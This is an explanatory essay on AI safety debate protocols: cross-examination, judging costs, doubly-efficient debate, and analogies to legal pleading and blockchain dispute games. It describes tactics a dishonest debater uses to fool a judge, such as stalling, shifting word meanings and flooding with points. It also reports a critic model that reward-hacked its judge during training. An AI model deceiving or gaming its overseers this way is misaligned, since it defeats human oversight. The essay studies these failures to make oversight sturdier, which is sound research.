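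In the team's first format, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same after the ice melted if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and then asked a new question. Barnes and colleagues saw this as an attempt to stall and take control of the debate. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions each side had answered, and debaters tended to repeat their most persuasive points in new words.

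The 2019 rules make this harder because each new round is about one challenged objection. A debater who writes about something else leaves that objection unanswered, and the judge may have to rule on it.

The rules don't stop a debater from claiming to be confused. Honest debaters also receive badly worded questions, so a judge can't treat every request for clarification as evasion. When the team made debaters commit to a specific claim, the debaters often reinterpreted it to suit whatever they were arguing at the time.

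### Fixing the answer in advance

The 2018 image test by Irving and colleagues gives early evidence that commitment helps honest debaters. An image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Both debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time to the classifier, up to a total of four or six. The researchers had trained the classifier on randomly chosen pixels, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

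One debater argued for the correct digit, and the other, the liar, tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. In one version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The liar could therefore work toward an 8 and switch to a 3 if the honest debater's pixels ruled out the 8. In the other version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge chose between that digit and the correct one.

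| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, liar free to switch | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Commitment reduced the liar's success rate from 25.6% to 11.1% with six pixels, and from 40.3% to 14.8% with four. It also made the order of play matter much less. With four pixels, the honest debater did 17 percentage points better when moving second if the liar could switch, but only 3 points better if the liar had committed.

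The committed liar could still choose the most promising lie, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. The liar's disadvantage therefore came from having to keep to one digit throughout a debate.

The successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. Without that restriction, an honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke.

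The experiment was much simpler than a debate in words. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and "8" has only one meaning. In a physics debate, a debater can commit to a sentence and later change what they mean by it.

### Changing what a word means

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge.

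Suppose the tub is full to the brim and the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, so it displaces 90 liters of water. At first, 70 liters of ice and 20 liters of air are below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the bubble and the ice sinks until 90 liters of it are below the waterline. The air weighed almost nothing, so the iceberg still displaces 90 liters and nothing spills.

| Meaning of "its displacement" | Before | After | "Its displacement increases" | "So water spills over" |
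|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 70 liters | 90 liters | True | Doesn't follow |
| Ice and air | 90 liters | 90 liters | False | Would follow |

The dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater attacks the premise, or the ice and the air together if the honest debater attacks the inference. This tactic resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Unlike a misleading argument from plainly true premises, this argument has a false part on either reading, but which part is false depends on the reading.

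The honest debater can point out the switch, but has to explain both meanings within 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple concepts. Judges can't just rule against ambiguity either, because honest debaters also write ambiguous sentences when space is short. Zooming can make the problem worse by separating a claim from the context that made it clear.

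### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination, which the honest debater used in the example about primes "between 5 and 10," is meant to pin down what a claim means. Under the 2019 rules, a debater can ask a question of up to 200 characters about any earlier claim, objection or answer. A copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent wrote that text, answers within the same limit. The debater can then show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack.

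In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the inference. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and show the judge any further refusal, since a debater who won't say whether a statement is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later.

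Answering inconsistently is also risky, because a debater may put the same question to about ten copies of its opponent. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. But the questioner can choose which answer to show the judge, which can hurt honest debaters too. An honest debater who misspeaks in 2% of answers has an 18% chance of misspeaking at least once in ten, and the judge may see only that answer.

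With language models, developers don't need to store a copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can remove the debate's earlier messages from the model's context and ask the same model the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate, asking whether a proposition is true or false, and bringing the answer back into the debate.

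### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends the range of problems that debate can solve in theory. The 2018 method of repeatedly halving a long computation works only if the debaters can write down the computer's memory at each midpoint. If the memory is larger than the judge can read, the dishonest debater can only summarize it, and the summary may fit a huge number of possible states.

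In the first round, this does little harm. Exactly one midpoint state follows from the starting state, and exactly one leads to the claimed final state. If the claim is false, these two states differ in at least one bit, and the honest debater can ask for that bit. In later rounds, the states at the start and end of the disputed stretch may be ambiguous summaries, so the honest debater may need to ask an impractical number of questions to tell which half is wrong.

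With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of any state. If the copy answers consistently, its answers form a complete record of the computation, although nobody has to write it down. The honest debater uses this record to narrow the dispute to one step, which has few enough bits for the judge to read. The dishonest debater must then either defend a false step or contradict the copy. Barnes and colleagues used this method to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

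Their argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can predict the copy's answers. A precise answer doesn't help when neither debater can find the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination in a simpler way for computations short enough to write out. Alice writes down the whole computation, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. Without cross-examination, the judge in their protocol must handle descriptions of the computer's memory, which takes longer when the computation uses more memory.

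### Where cross-examination can fail

The dishonest debater needs to give answers that the opponent can't predict but that all of its own copies would give. In self-play, the opponent is also a copy, so these two aims conflict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they choose different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors. In the ordinary game, a player can avoid this by choosing at random, but two teammates who did so would match only a third of the time. The researchers thought that debate with cross-examination probably has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

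Cross-examination is also hard to test with people, because nobody can save a copy of a person. One substitute is to return to the earlier round when a debater gives an unexpected answer, have the debater confirm it, and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

Another substitute uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner answers the same question, having seen the debate only up to the original statement. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this, and a commenter soon found a flaw. A team with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge any answer, because a blind guess is right half the time.

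The commenter suggested asking a yes-or-no question instead and ruling against Bob if he and his partner disagree. But Alice could then ask something so obscure that honest partners might disagree. Another reader pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to always say yes. Barnes and Christiano later described a version in which the partner simply answers the questions, so debaters have a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

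Even a consistent debater can choose which true points to raise. Holland and colleagues proved their result about hidden signals for a protocol that already includes cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate has no counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, while still avoiding obfuscated arguments.

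### Reopening the same question

When a coin toss decides who picks the next branch, a dishonest debater can stall by returning to the same question. They can also stall with circular reasoning, supporting X with Y and Y with X until the rounds run out.

Barnes and Christiano attach a score penalty to this choice, similar to the deposit that some computing systems require from anyone who disputes a result. After each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the penalty in order to choose the next branch. If only one would, that debater chooses, and if both would, a random draw decides which of them chooses. Repeating a question then lowers a debater's score, while an honest debater needs to accept the penalty only until the argument reaches a claim the judge can check.

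The right penalty for each choice depends on how much a debater can gain by stalling. Suppose a debater gets 100 points for winning and none for losing, and loses 2 points for each choice. Repeating a question five times takes away 10 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A larger penalty would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest debaters from pursuing an error they might not find.

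### Rejecting one step after another

In the long proof that Irving and colleagues describe, the critic can't reject one step after another, because the critic has to name the first mistake. An honest critic therefore has to find the first step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, and finding a false statement isn't enough. Suppose step 300 is wrong, and step 700 is false only because it follows from step 300. A critic who calls step 700 the first mistake has accepted step 300, so the defender can show that step 700 follows from the earlier steps and win with a bad proof.

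The rule also depends on the steps having an agreed order, but informal arguments often support a conclusion with several independent points. OpenAI's 2019 rules limit serial objections without requiring an order, because a critic who loses the round on one objection loses the debate and can't try the others.

### Making too many points at once

A debater can also make more weak points than the opponent has time to answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes this in American policy debate. Two teams of two debate for about 90 minutes, and many speakers read at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. The author wondered whether AI debaters with limited tokens would similarly adopt a compressed, inhuman language.

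The OpenAI rules limit length instead of time. A debater's objections in a round share a limit of 250 characters, so five objections get about 50 characters each. This limits how much the judge has to read, but a short objection may be harder to understand.

Google DeepMind researchers had to limit the length of the critic model's visible output in their experiments on training with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions had "catastrophic" flaws. Without the limit, it learned to fool the judge, and accuracy collapsed during training. The researchers acknowledged that the limit might also have cut out substantive criticism.

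Making extra points is also risky under Irving and colleagues' rule that one flaw can decide the debate. If nine points are sound and the tenth is misleading, the opponent can attack only the tenth. The researchers wanted debaters to reduce a large argument to "a single line of most contentious points."

A debater can also overwhelm an opponent by saving the best point for last. Policy debate bars new arguments in the final four speeches, and the post suggests a similar rule for AI debate, in response to research in which critics held back their best criticism until their last turn. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI safety debate, pointed out that this rule suits debates where both sides present their whole case at the start. Recursive debate is meant for arguments too large to present in full. Elasky suggested using Barnes and Christiano's payments,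 so that a debater can pay for another round to answer a false claim made late in the debate.

Another former debater, David Africa, thought competitive debating could teach researchers more about how debate fails than about its potential. Africa gave the example of debaters who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward those phrases.

### Leaving the judge confused

Confusion can help a losing debater even when the rules don't allow a draw. A judge who has to name a winner but can't follow the dispute can only guess, so a debater with a 10% chance of winning could raise it to 50% by making both arguments impossible to understand.

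Numbered references remove some accidental confusion. Debaters can refer to a passage by its number, and the judge can trust that the number stands for the exact words. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading behavior that the other debater exposes, even if the original question remains unanswered. Quotes from cross-examination can help an honest debater expose such behavior.

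These measures help only if the judge can tell who caused the confusion. In the iceberg debate, an honest explanation may need to distinguish weight from volume, and ice from air, so a judge who ruled against whoever drew the most distinctions could easily punish the honest debater. Cross-examination may also give dishonest debaters new ways to cause confusion. Once the debates worked reliably, Barnes and colleagues planned to look for such tactics by asking harder questions, inviting outsiders to try to break the rules, and possibly offering a bounty.

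## How much judging effort does one path save?

If every claim in an argument tree splits into q subclaims and the tree has d levels of splitting, it has qᵈ leaves. In a debate about it, the judge sees d rounds and one leaf claim. With q = 4, the most the OpenAI rules allow, and d = 6, the tree has 4⁶ = 4,096 leaves and 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 separate arguments above them. The judge reads six rounds of at most 1,000 characters each, or about 1,000 words in total. Each further level multiplies the number of leaves by four but adds only one round.

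| Levels | Leaves | Arguments in the full tree | Characters on one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 21 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,365 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 349,525 | 10,000 |

The saving is therefore exponential in the depth of the tree. But this calculation covers only one judge's work in one debate. The total work depends on how many rulings the judge makes, how much the judge must read to make them, how many debates each question needs, and how much computation the debaters do.

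### Four costs

The number of rulings is the easiest part of the judge's work to reduce. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of a debate the judge must read, however long the debate is. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a logic circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million, and then three more bits for Alice's values of that gate and its two inputs. If the answer depends on a million input bits, no judge can settle the debate by reading fewer than about 20 bits.

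Following a path can take the judge longer than this. If the circuit is 1,000 layers deep, a debate that moves down one gate at a time has about 1,000 steps, and the judge has to read all of them to see where the path ends. Naming that gate directly takes only 23 bits, but Alice has to write out a million values first.

A judge can spend far more time reading than ruling. At 240 words a minute, reading the six rounds in the example takes about four minutes. Reading one side's arguments in the full tree, at 250 characters each, would take nearly four hours. The path saves less when each round contains a lot of text. If the debaters repeatedly halve a million-step computation and each memory state is 10,000 characters long, the judge reads about 200,000 characters to rule on one step.

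Repeating the debate multiplies both of these amounts. The protocol of Li and colleagues may need 190 runs for one question, which would take almost 32 hours at ten minutes each.

The judge's budget doesn't include the debaters' computation. In the tree with 4,096 leaves, Bob may have to assess every leaf to learn which branch is false.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theory, an honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the number of human judgments stays constant as problems get longer. One of their motivating examples is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. They wanted developers to be able to train the model on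 whole contracts while showing human raters only a small, fixed number of sentences.

The paper's warm-up protocol applies the halving method to a program that runs for T steps and may ask for human judgments. Alice gives the program's state at each midpoint, Bob picks the half he says contains the error, and the judge checks the one step that is left. If that step calls for human judgment, the judge asks a person.

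An honest Alice runs the program once and reads the midpoints off her record. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round. These stretches take T steps, then T/2, T/4 and so on, so he runs fewer than 2T steps in total. The judge reads about log T memory states.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can always win in time of order T log T, with a constant number of human judgments, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The extra factor of log T comes from keeping track of the program's position in memory, and is only about 20 when T is a million steps. With cross-examination, the judge doesn't have to read whole memory states.

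The theorem covers problems where a person with enough time could check a complete written record of the reasoning. The record may be very long, but its length must be polynomial in the size of the problem. The debaters can come up with the method themselves. For example, if a researcher asked whether caffeine improves learning without saying how to find out, Alice would propose a plan, justify each part and carry it out, and Bob could object to any step, including a justification. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reaches its answer by a computation that no person could follow, even with unlimited time.

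A "constant" number of judgments can still be large. When people disagree, the number grows with K², where K limits how much small errors can shift the final result. With the constants in the published proof, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments if Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues weren't trying to make this number small, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The proof also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning a single debate. To raise this to 95%, the judge would have to take the majority verdict of about 65 debates.

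The saving disappears when K is large. Suppose Alice reports the result of a yes-or-no poll of n people. If the question is what the average answer was, small errors barely change the result, so K is small. But if the question is whether an odd number of people said yes, a single error reverses the result. K is then about n, and the protocol needs on the order of n² judgments. Asking all n people would take fewer.

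### The debaters still have to search the tree

The time T includes assessing every leaf, so it is at least qᵈ for an argument with qᵈ leaves. Li and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases.

With four branches and 20 levels, the tree has about 1.1 trillion leaves. The judge would read at most 20,000 characters. A model that assessed one leaf per second would need about 35,000 years to assess the whole tree, but a million copies could finish in 13 days. How large an argument a debate can check may therefore depend more on the developer's computing budget than on the judge's time.

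The debaters can avoid this search only if they can tell more quickly which branch is false, and they can't when the argument is obfuscated.

### A target of ten minutes

The OpenAI team's target, more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes, is a more practical measure than the number of leaves. It accounts for the time spent reading, understanding the context and ruling, as well as the accuracy of the verdicts. In the six-round example, a judge who reads for four minutes has six left to think about the last claim.

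Barnes and colleagues first planned to collect many verdicts from paid online workers and compare them statistically with two baselines, the judge's accuracy before seeing any information and after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. They switched to a fixed threshold partly because they could measure it faster. They also wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that.

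The team published no average judging time or success rate for its zooming rules. The only judging time it reported was about an hour, for earlier free-form debates that still didn't work reliably. The target therefore meant reaching better verdicts in about a sixth of that time, and it is unclear how close the new rules came.

Even ten minutes of judging per debate is a long time if training requires many debates. Judging 100,000 of them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

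### Training a model to imitate the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that this model doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so it should need less training data. Developers can test the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. If people judged 5,000 of the 100,000 debates and the model judged the rest, human judging time would fall to about 830 hours.

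After training, people may not need to judge at all. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the debaters still run the protocol when a user asks a question, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

People then spend some of their effort collecting good verdicts and checking the model. They have to keep checking during training, because better debaters will produce claims unlike those in the original 5,000 debates. The model may also repeat one mistake in thousands of debates before anyone notices, and the debaters earn rewards for finding such mistakes.

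Research on model judges gives mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models judged claims about COVID-19 while imitating people with particular demographic profiles and beliefs. With debate, they were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Their higher accuracy means the imitation was imperfect, since a faithful copy would have made the people's mistakes too. In one test by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, though the drop may have been due to chance. Neither model had been trained to copy human judges, so the test mainly shows that developers can't swap one model judge for another without checking it.

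### Certifying an answer and learning it

A verdict that takes little judging effort on one question doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to answer the next one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory shows an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. They model training as a series of questions. For each one, a Proposer predicts the answer and a Responder argues against it. Both debaters then learn the judge's verdict but never the correct answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept.

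In one example, the same question keeps coming up, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. With the strong argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says, while with the weak one, the Responder decides the verdict. If the Proposer chooses its first answer and argument at random, it has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder never challenges that answer, the Proposer will keep giving it forever.

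Such a Responder still counts as optimal in the worst case under the usual win-loss scoring, because every Responder loses every round against a Proposer that always makes the right argument. Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided. The Proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The next example shows that opponents can fail even with this scoring. One question comes up repeatedly, and the first verdict on it reveals the answer. The debaters know that the answer to every other question is no, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, but opponents may answer half of the questions wrongly, however long training lasts. If the recurring question never came up, the Proposer couldn't avoid losing half of its debates, so guessing forever on that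 question doesn't make its worst case worse.

This example relies on measuring strategies only by their worst case. In ordinary training, the Proposer would be penalized for each wrong guess, so it would probably learn the recurring answer quickly. Still, the example shows that a good worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure learning.

The result about mistaken verdicts matters more for judging effort. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some problems k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In learning from debates, the error rate may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labeled answers, it can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels. Rushing the judge could therefore save a few minutes per debate but make the trained model much less accurate.

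### When the saving is exponential, polynomial or nil

The saving is exponential when Bob can tell which branch is false at every level and the judge can rule correctly on the leaf. The number of rounds then grows with the depth d, while the number of leaves grows as qᵈ. A dispute about a program that both debaters can run meets these conditions, as does prime counting if Bob knows the correct counts.

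If Bob has to pick branches at random, the saving is at best polynomial. Suppose every claim rests on 99 papers and Alice always says that 66 of them support it, so that ρ is about 4. Because 99 to the power of 0.3 is about 4, the number of debates grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power of 0.3. With six levels, the tree has 99⁶ leaves (nearly a trillion), and the judge needs about 12,000 rulings for a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

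Following one path saves no effort if every subclaim must be true and nobody knows which one is false. The tree with four branches and six levels then also has a ρ of 4, so the judge again needs about 12,000 rulings. Checking all 4,096 leaves of that tree would take a third of the effort.

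## What do law and computing show about narrowing disputes?

English courts were narrowing lawsuits to a single question centuries before anyone proposed AI safety debate. More recently, computer scientists have built systems that settle a disputed calculation by repeatedly halving the disputed part until one step remains. Lawyers had to argue in ordinary language, as debaters do, and the courts' rules for narrowing disputes caused so much trouble that Parliament eventually replaced them. The computing systems have much stronger guarantees, but they handle only exact calculations.

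### Pleading until one issue remained

In a common-law action, the parties exchanged formal statements, called pleadings, before any trial. The English barrister Henry John Stephen published the standard treatise on pleading in 1824. In a later American edition, *Principles of Pleading in Civil Actions* (1901), Stephen explains that English pleading made the parties find the disputed question themselves, while other legal systems let each side state its case at length and then left someone to work out where they disagreed. He traces the English practice to the days when lawyers pleaded aloud and the court had to remember what they had said. The court also needed to know what kind of question it faced, because judges decided questions of law and juries decided most questions of fact.

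The plaintiff began with a declaration. After that, each party in turn could reply in one of three ways:

- A traverse denied a fact that the opponent had alleged.
- A demurrer objected that the alleged facts, even if true, were not enough in law.
- A confession and avoidance accepted the facts but added a new one that removed their legal effect.

In the terms of AI safety debate, a traverse disputes a premise and a demurrer disputes an inference. Either one normally produced an issue and ended the exchange. Only a confession and avoidance kept the exchange going, and each one had to introduce a new relevant fact. Stephen argued that pleading had to end because no case has an unlimited supply of such facts. Lawyers had names for seven successive pleadings, ending with the surrebutter, and very few cases went further.

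One of Stephen's examples concerns a landlord who sues a tenant for failing to repair a house.

| Pleading | Party | What the party says | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Landlord | The tenant broke the lease by not repairing the house | Opening claim |
| Plea | Tenant | The landlord later signed a deed giving up the claim | Confession and avoidance |
| Replication | Landlord | I signed because the tenant had unlawfully imprisoned me | Confession and avoidance |
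| Rejoinder | Tenant | The landlord signed freely | Traverse |

The jury now has to decide only whether the landlord signed under duress. The tenant has admitted that the house needed repairs, so nobody has to prove it. If the jury finds duress, the landlord wins, and Stephen's sample verdict awards him £50. If he offers no proof of duress, he loses. The verdict on one leaf claim settles an AI safety debate in much the same way.

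A party who faced several important allegations could also choose which one to deny. But the original system allowed only one issue per claim. Stephen describes a man whose creditor sues him on a bond. The man may have signed it under duress, and the creditor may also have released him from it later. Either fact would defeat the claim, but he could plead only one. If he picked the one he couldn't prove, he lost, however good the other defense was.

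### When the last question decided nothing

Sometimes the parties narrowed their dispute to the wrong question. Suppose a debtor who promised to pay £10 10s. pleads that he paid £10. The creditor should demur, because paying £10 would not be enough. If he instead denies that the debtor paid £10, the jury will decide a question that doesn't settle the case. The court could then order a repleader, which made the parties plead again from the first faulty pleading.

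Judges could also override a verdict. If a defendant admitted the claim and relied on an excuse that was true but legally worthless, the jury would find in his favor, but the court could still give judgment for the plaintiff. Judges were supposed to examine the whole record before every judgment, in case the parties had overlooked a question of law. But according to Stephen, they actually saw the record only if there was a demurrer, so the losing party usually had to raise the problem.

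The OpenAI debate rules have no equivalent of a repleader, so even a debate that ends on an irrelevant point has a winner.

### Stricter rules made pleading worse

Common-law pleading punished small slips in wording. In one of Stephen's cases, a plaintiff said that a lease required repairs "when and as need should require," but the lease added "and at farthest after notice." The missing words changed the obligation, so the jury had to find against him. Two centuries before Stephen, the judge Edward Coke complained that lawyers argued more about the manner of pleading than about the matter itself.

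Many defendants avoided these traps by pleading the general issue, a broad denial that let them raise almost any defense at trial. This was simpler for them, but it left the jury with a case nobody had narrowed. The *Civil Procedure Act, 1833*, aimed to reduce costs by leaving the jury's questions "less at large," and it let the judges write new rules. Stephen sat on the commission whose report led to those rules, which took effect in 1834 and required detailed pleading in many cases where it had been optional.

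The legal historian William Holdsworth concluded in *The New Rules of Pleading of the Hilary Term, 1834* (1923) that the reform mostly made the old system's problems worse. In 1851, another commission found that technical objections had greatly increased. Defendants with no real defense were filing "subtle and tricky pleas" to provoke such objections and gain time.

Parliament then changed direction with the *Common Law Procedure Act 1852*, which removed several formalities. With the court's permission, a party could now deny the facts and challenge their legal sufficiency at the same time, and could raise several points at any stage. Parties could therefore keep more issues open, but had to pay the other side's costs on any they lost, even if they won the others. According to Holdsworth, the old problems didn't disappear until the Judicature Acts of the 1870s introduced a new system of procedure.

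Other parts of the legal system were changing too, so this history is not a controlled test. But the commissioners gave a specific account of how the 1834 rules failed, and it also applies to debate. Rules that require more precise statements also give a dishonest party more chances to object to their wording.

### How courts narrow disputes now

Modern courts usually narrow a case to a list of issues rather than a single one. Under Rule 16 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can meet the lawyers before trial to simplify the issues. The final pretrial order then governs the trial, and the judge may change it only to prevent "manifest injustice."

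Rule 36 lets one party ask the other to admit a fact or the way the law applies to it. A party who doesn't respond within 30 days has normally admitted the point. If a party refuses to admit something the other side later proves, the court can make the refusing party pay the cost of proving it. Lawyers can abuse this rule by sending hundreds of requests in the hope that the other side will miss a deadline, or by quibbling over wording to avoid admitting an obvious fact.

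In England, a court can tell opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. Their agreement doesn't bind the parties unless the parties accept it. Judges have criticized experts who let lawyers suggest changes to a draft, because the statement may then reflect the lawyers' tactics instead of the experts' opinions.

In arbitration, terms of reference can list the issues at the start, and under International Chamber of Commerce rules a party needs permission to add claims outside them. Arbitrators often manage disputes about documents with a Redfern schedule, a table that lists each request, the reasons for it, the objection and the decision. In construction disputes, a Scott schedule does something similar for each alleged defect. These tables keep each disagreement short but don't limit their number, so a party can still fill them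 with hundreds of minor complaints.

Narrowing a case beforehand doesn't necessarily save time. In a controlled experiment on personal injury cases in New Jersey, mandatory pretrial conferences led to better-presented trials but didn't shorten them or produce more settlements (Maurice Rosenberg, *The Pretrial Conference and Effective Justice*, 1964).

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes something like the English experts' meeting for AI systems. Two AI consultants settle what they can and give the judge only the "crux" of their remaining disagreement. The paper proves, under its assumptions about how much more capable the consultants are, that this works better than competitive debate when the judge is weak. The judge still depends on the agreed points being true, but two copies of one model may agree because they share a mistake. In a debate, a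 system that notices a false point can at least win by exposing it.

### Two servers and a weak referee

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum considered a person with a weak computer who pays others to run a long calculation. The person gives the same job to several servers and can determine the correct result as long as one of them is honest. If the servers disagree, a referee narrows their dispute by halving the calculation, as in the 2018 debate proposal.

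The servers don't have to send the referee everything in their memory. They send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole memory. Nobody can feasibly find two different memories with the same fingerprint, so a server that has sent one can't later pretend that its memory contained something else. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which describes a version for blockchains, sets out the procedure:

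1. Each server gives the referee the fingerprint of its final result. If they match, there is no dispute.
2. Otherwise, the referee asks for fingerprints at the midpoint. If those match, the servers first disagree in the second half, and if they don't, in the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until the servers agree on the fingerprint before a certain step but not on the one after it.
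4. One server reveals the few pieces of memory that this step uses, with a short proof that they match the agreed fingerprint. The referee runs the step and sees which server was right.

The search must succeed because the servers start in the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a first step where their states differ. The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory. For a trillion-step calculation, the search takes about 40 halvings.

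As in debate, splitting the calculation into more parts means fewer rounds but more data in each. The protocol in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) uses such splits to reduce the number of exchanges on the blockchain. In *BitVMX* (2024), a system for Bitcoin, the parties agree in advance on a maximum of l rounds with n parts each, which limits the program to nˡ steps. With ten parts and nine rounds, they can dispute a program of up to a billion steps.

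The method also works on ordinary software. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. The researchers tested it on commercial cloud servers and found it efficient for the servers and the client.

Catching one lie can settle later disputes. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a verifier consults two provers, at least one of whom is honest. When they first disagree, the verifier checks the disputed answer once with a trusted source. It then trusts the prover who was right whenever a later question of that kind comes up. This is safe only because the source always gives the correct answer. If a human judge ruled wrongly on the first dispute, the same rule would make the judge trust the liar from then on.

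### Deposits and clocks

Blockchains use this method to protect large amounts of money. Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Computing on it is expensive because they all repeat the same calculations. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts a claim about the result to Ethereum. An "optimistic" rollup accepts the claim unless someone challenges it in time. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, together held more than $30 billion in February 2025.

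*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute protocol that Arbitrum introduced in 2020. In each round, the defender supplies a midpoint and the challenger picks which half to dispute. When one step remains, Ethereum checks the defender's proof of it. In practice, Arbitrum split the calculation into more than two parts and had the parties swap roles after each split, which roughly halved the number of rounds.

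Both parties put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. Each party also has a clock that runs during its turn, as in chess. A party whose clock runs out loses.

The moves take only a few hours, but the clocks have to allow much more time because an attacker might temporarily stop an honest party's messages from reaching Ethereum. Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week for this. One dispute can therefore last two weeks if the dishonest party uses up its own clock and blocks the honest party's messages for a week. The current challenge window is 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's technical guide to *BoLD*.

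Deposits discourage false claims, but honest parties need money for them too. An attacker could start so many disputes that honest parties run out of funds before they get their deposits back. Alvarez and colleagues say a system can realistically make attackers spend ten times as much as honest parties do.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the system also needs somebody to notice a false claim. If nobody cheats, there are no forfeited deposits to pay the people who check, so they may stop checking. The paper proposes random tests of whether they are still checking.

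### Losing on purpose

Under Arbitrum's original protocol, a party could post the correct result and still lose by giving a false midpoint or letting its clock run out. Attackers could delay a verdict by having one of them post a false result while the others posted the correct one and then lost to the first as slowly as possible. With N attackers, this could take about 2N challenge periods, so ten attackers could delay a result for around 20 weeks at the cost of ten deposits. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

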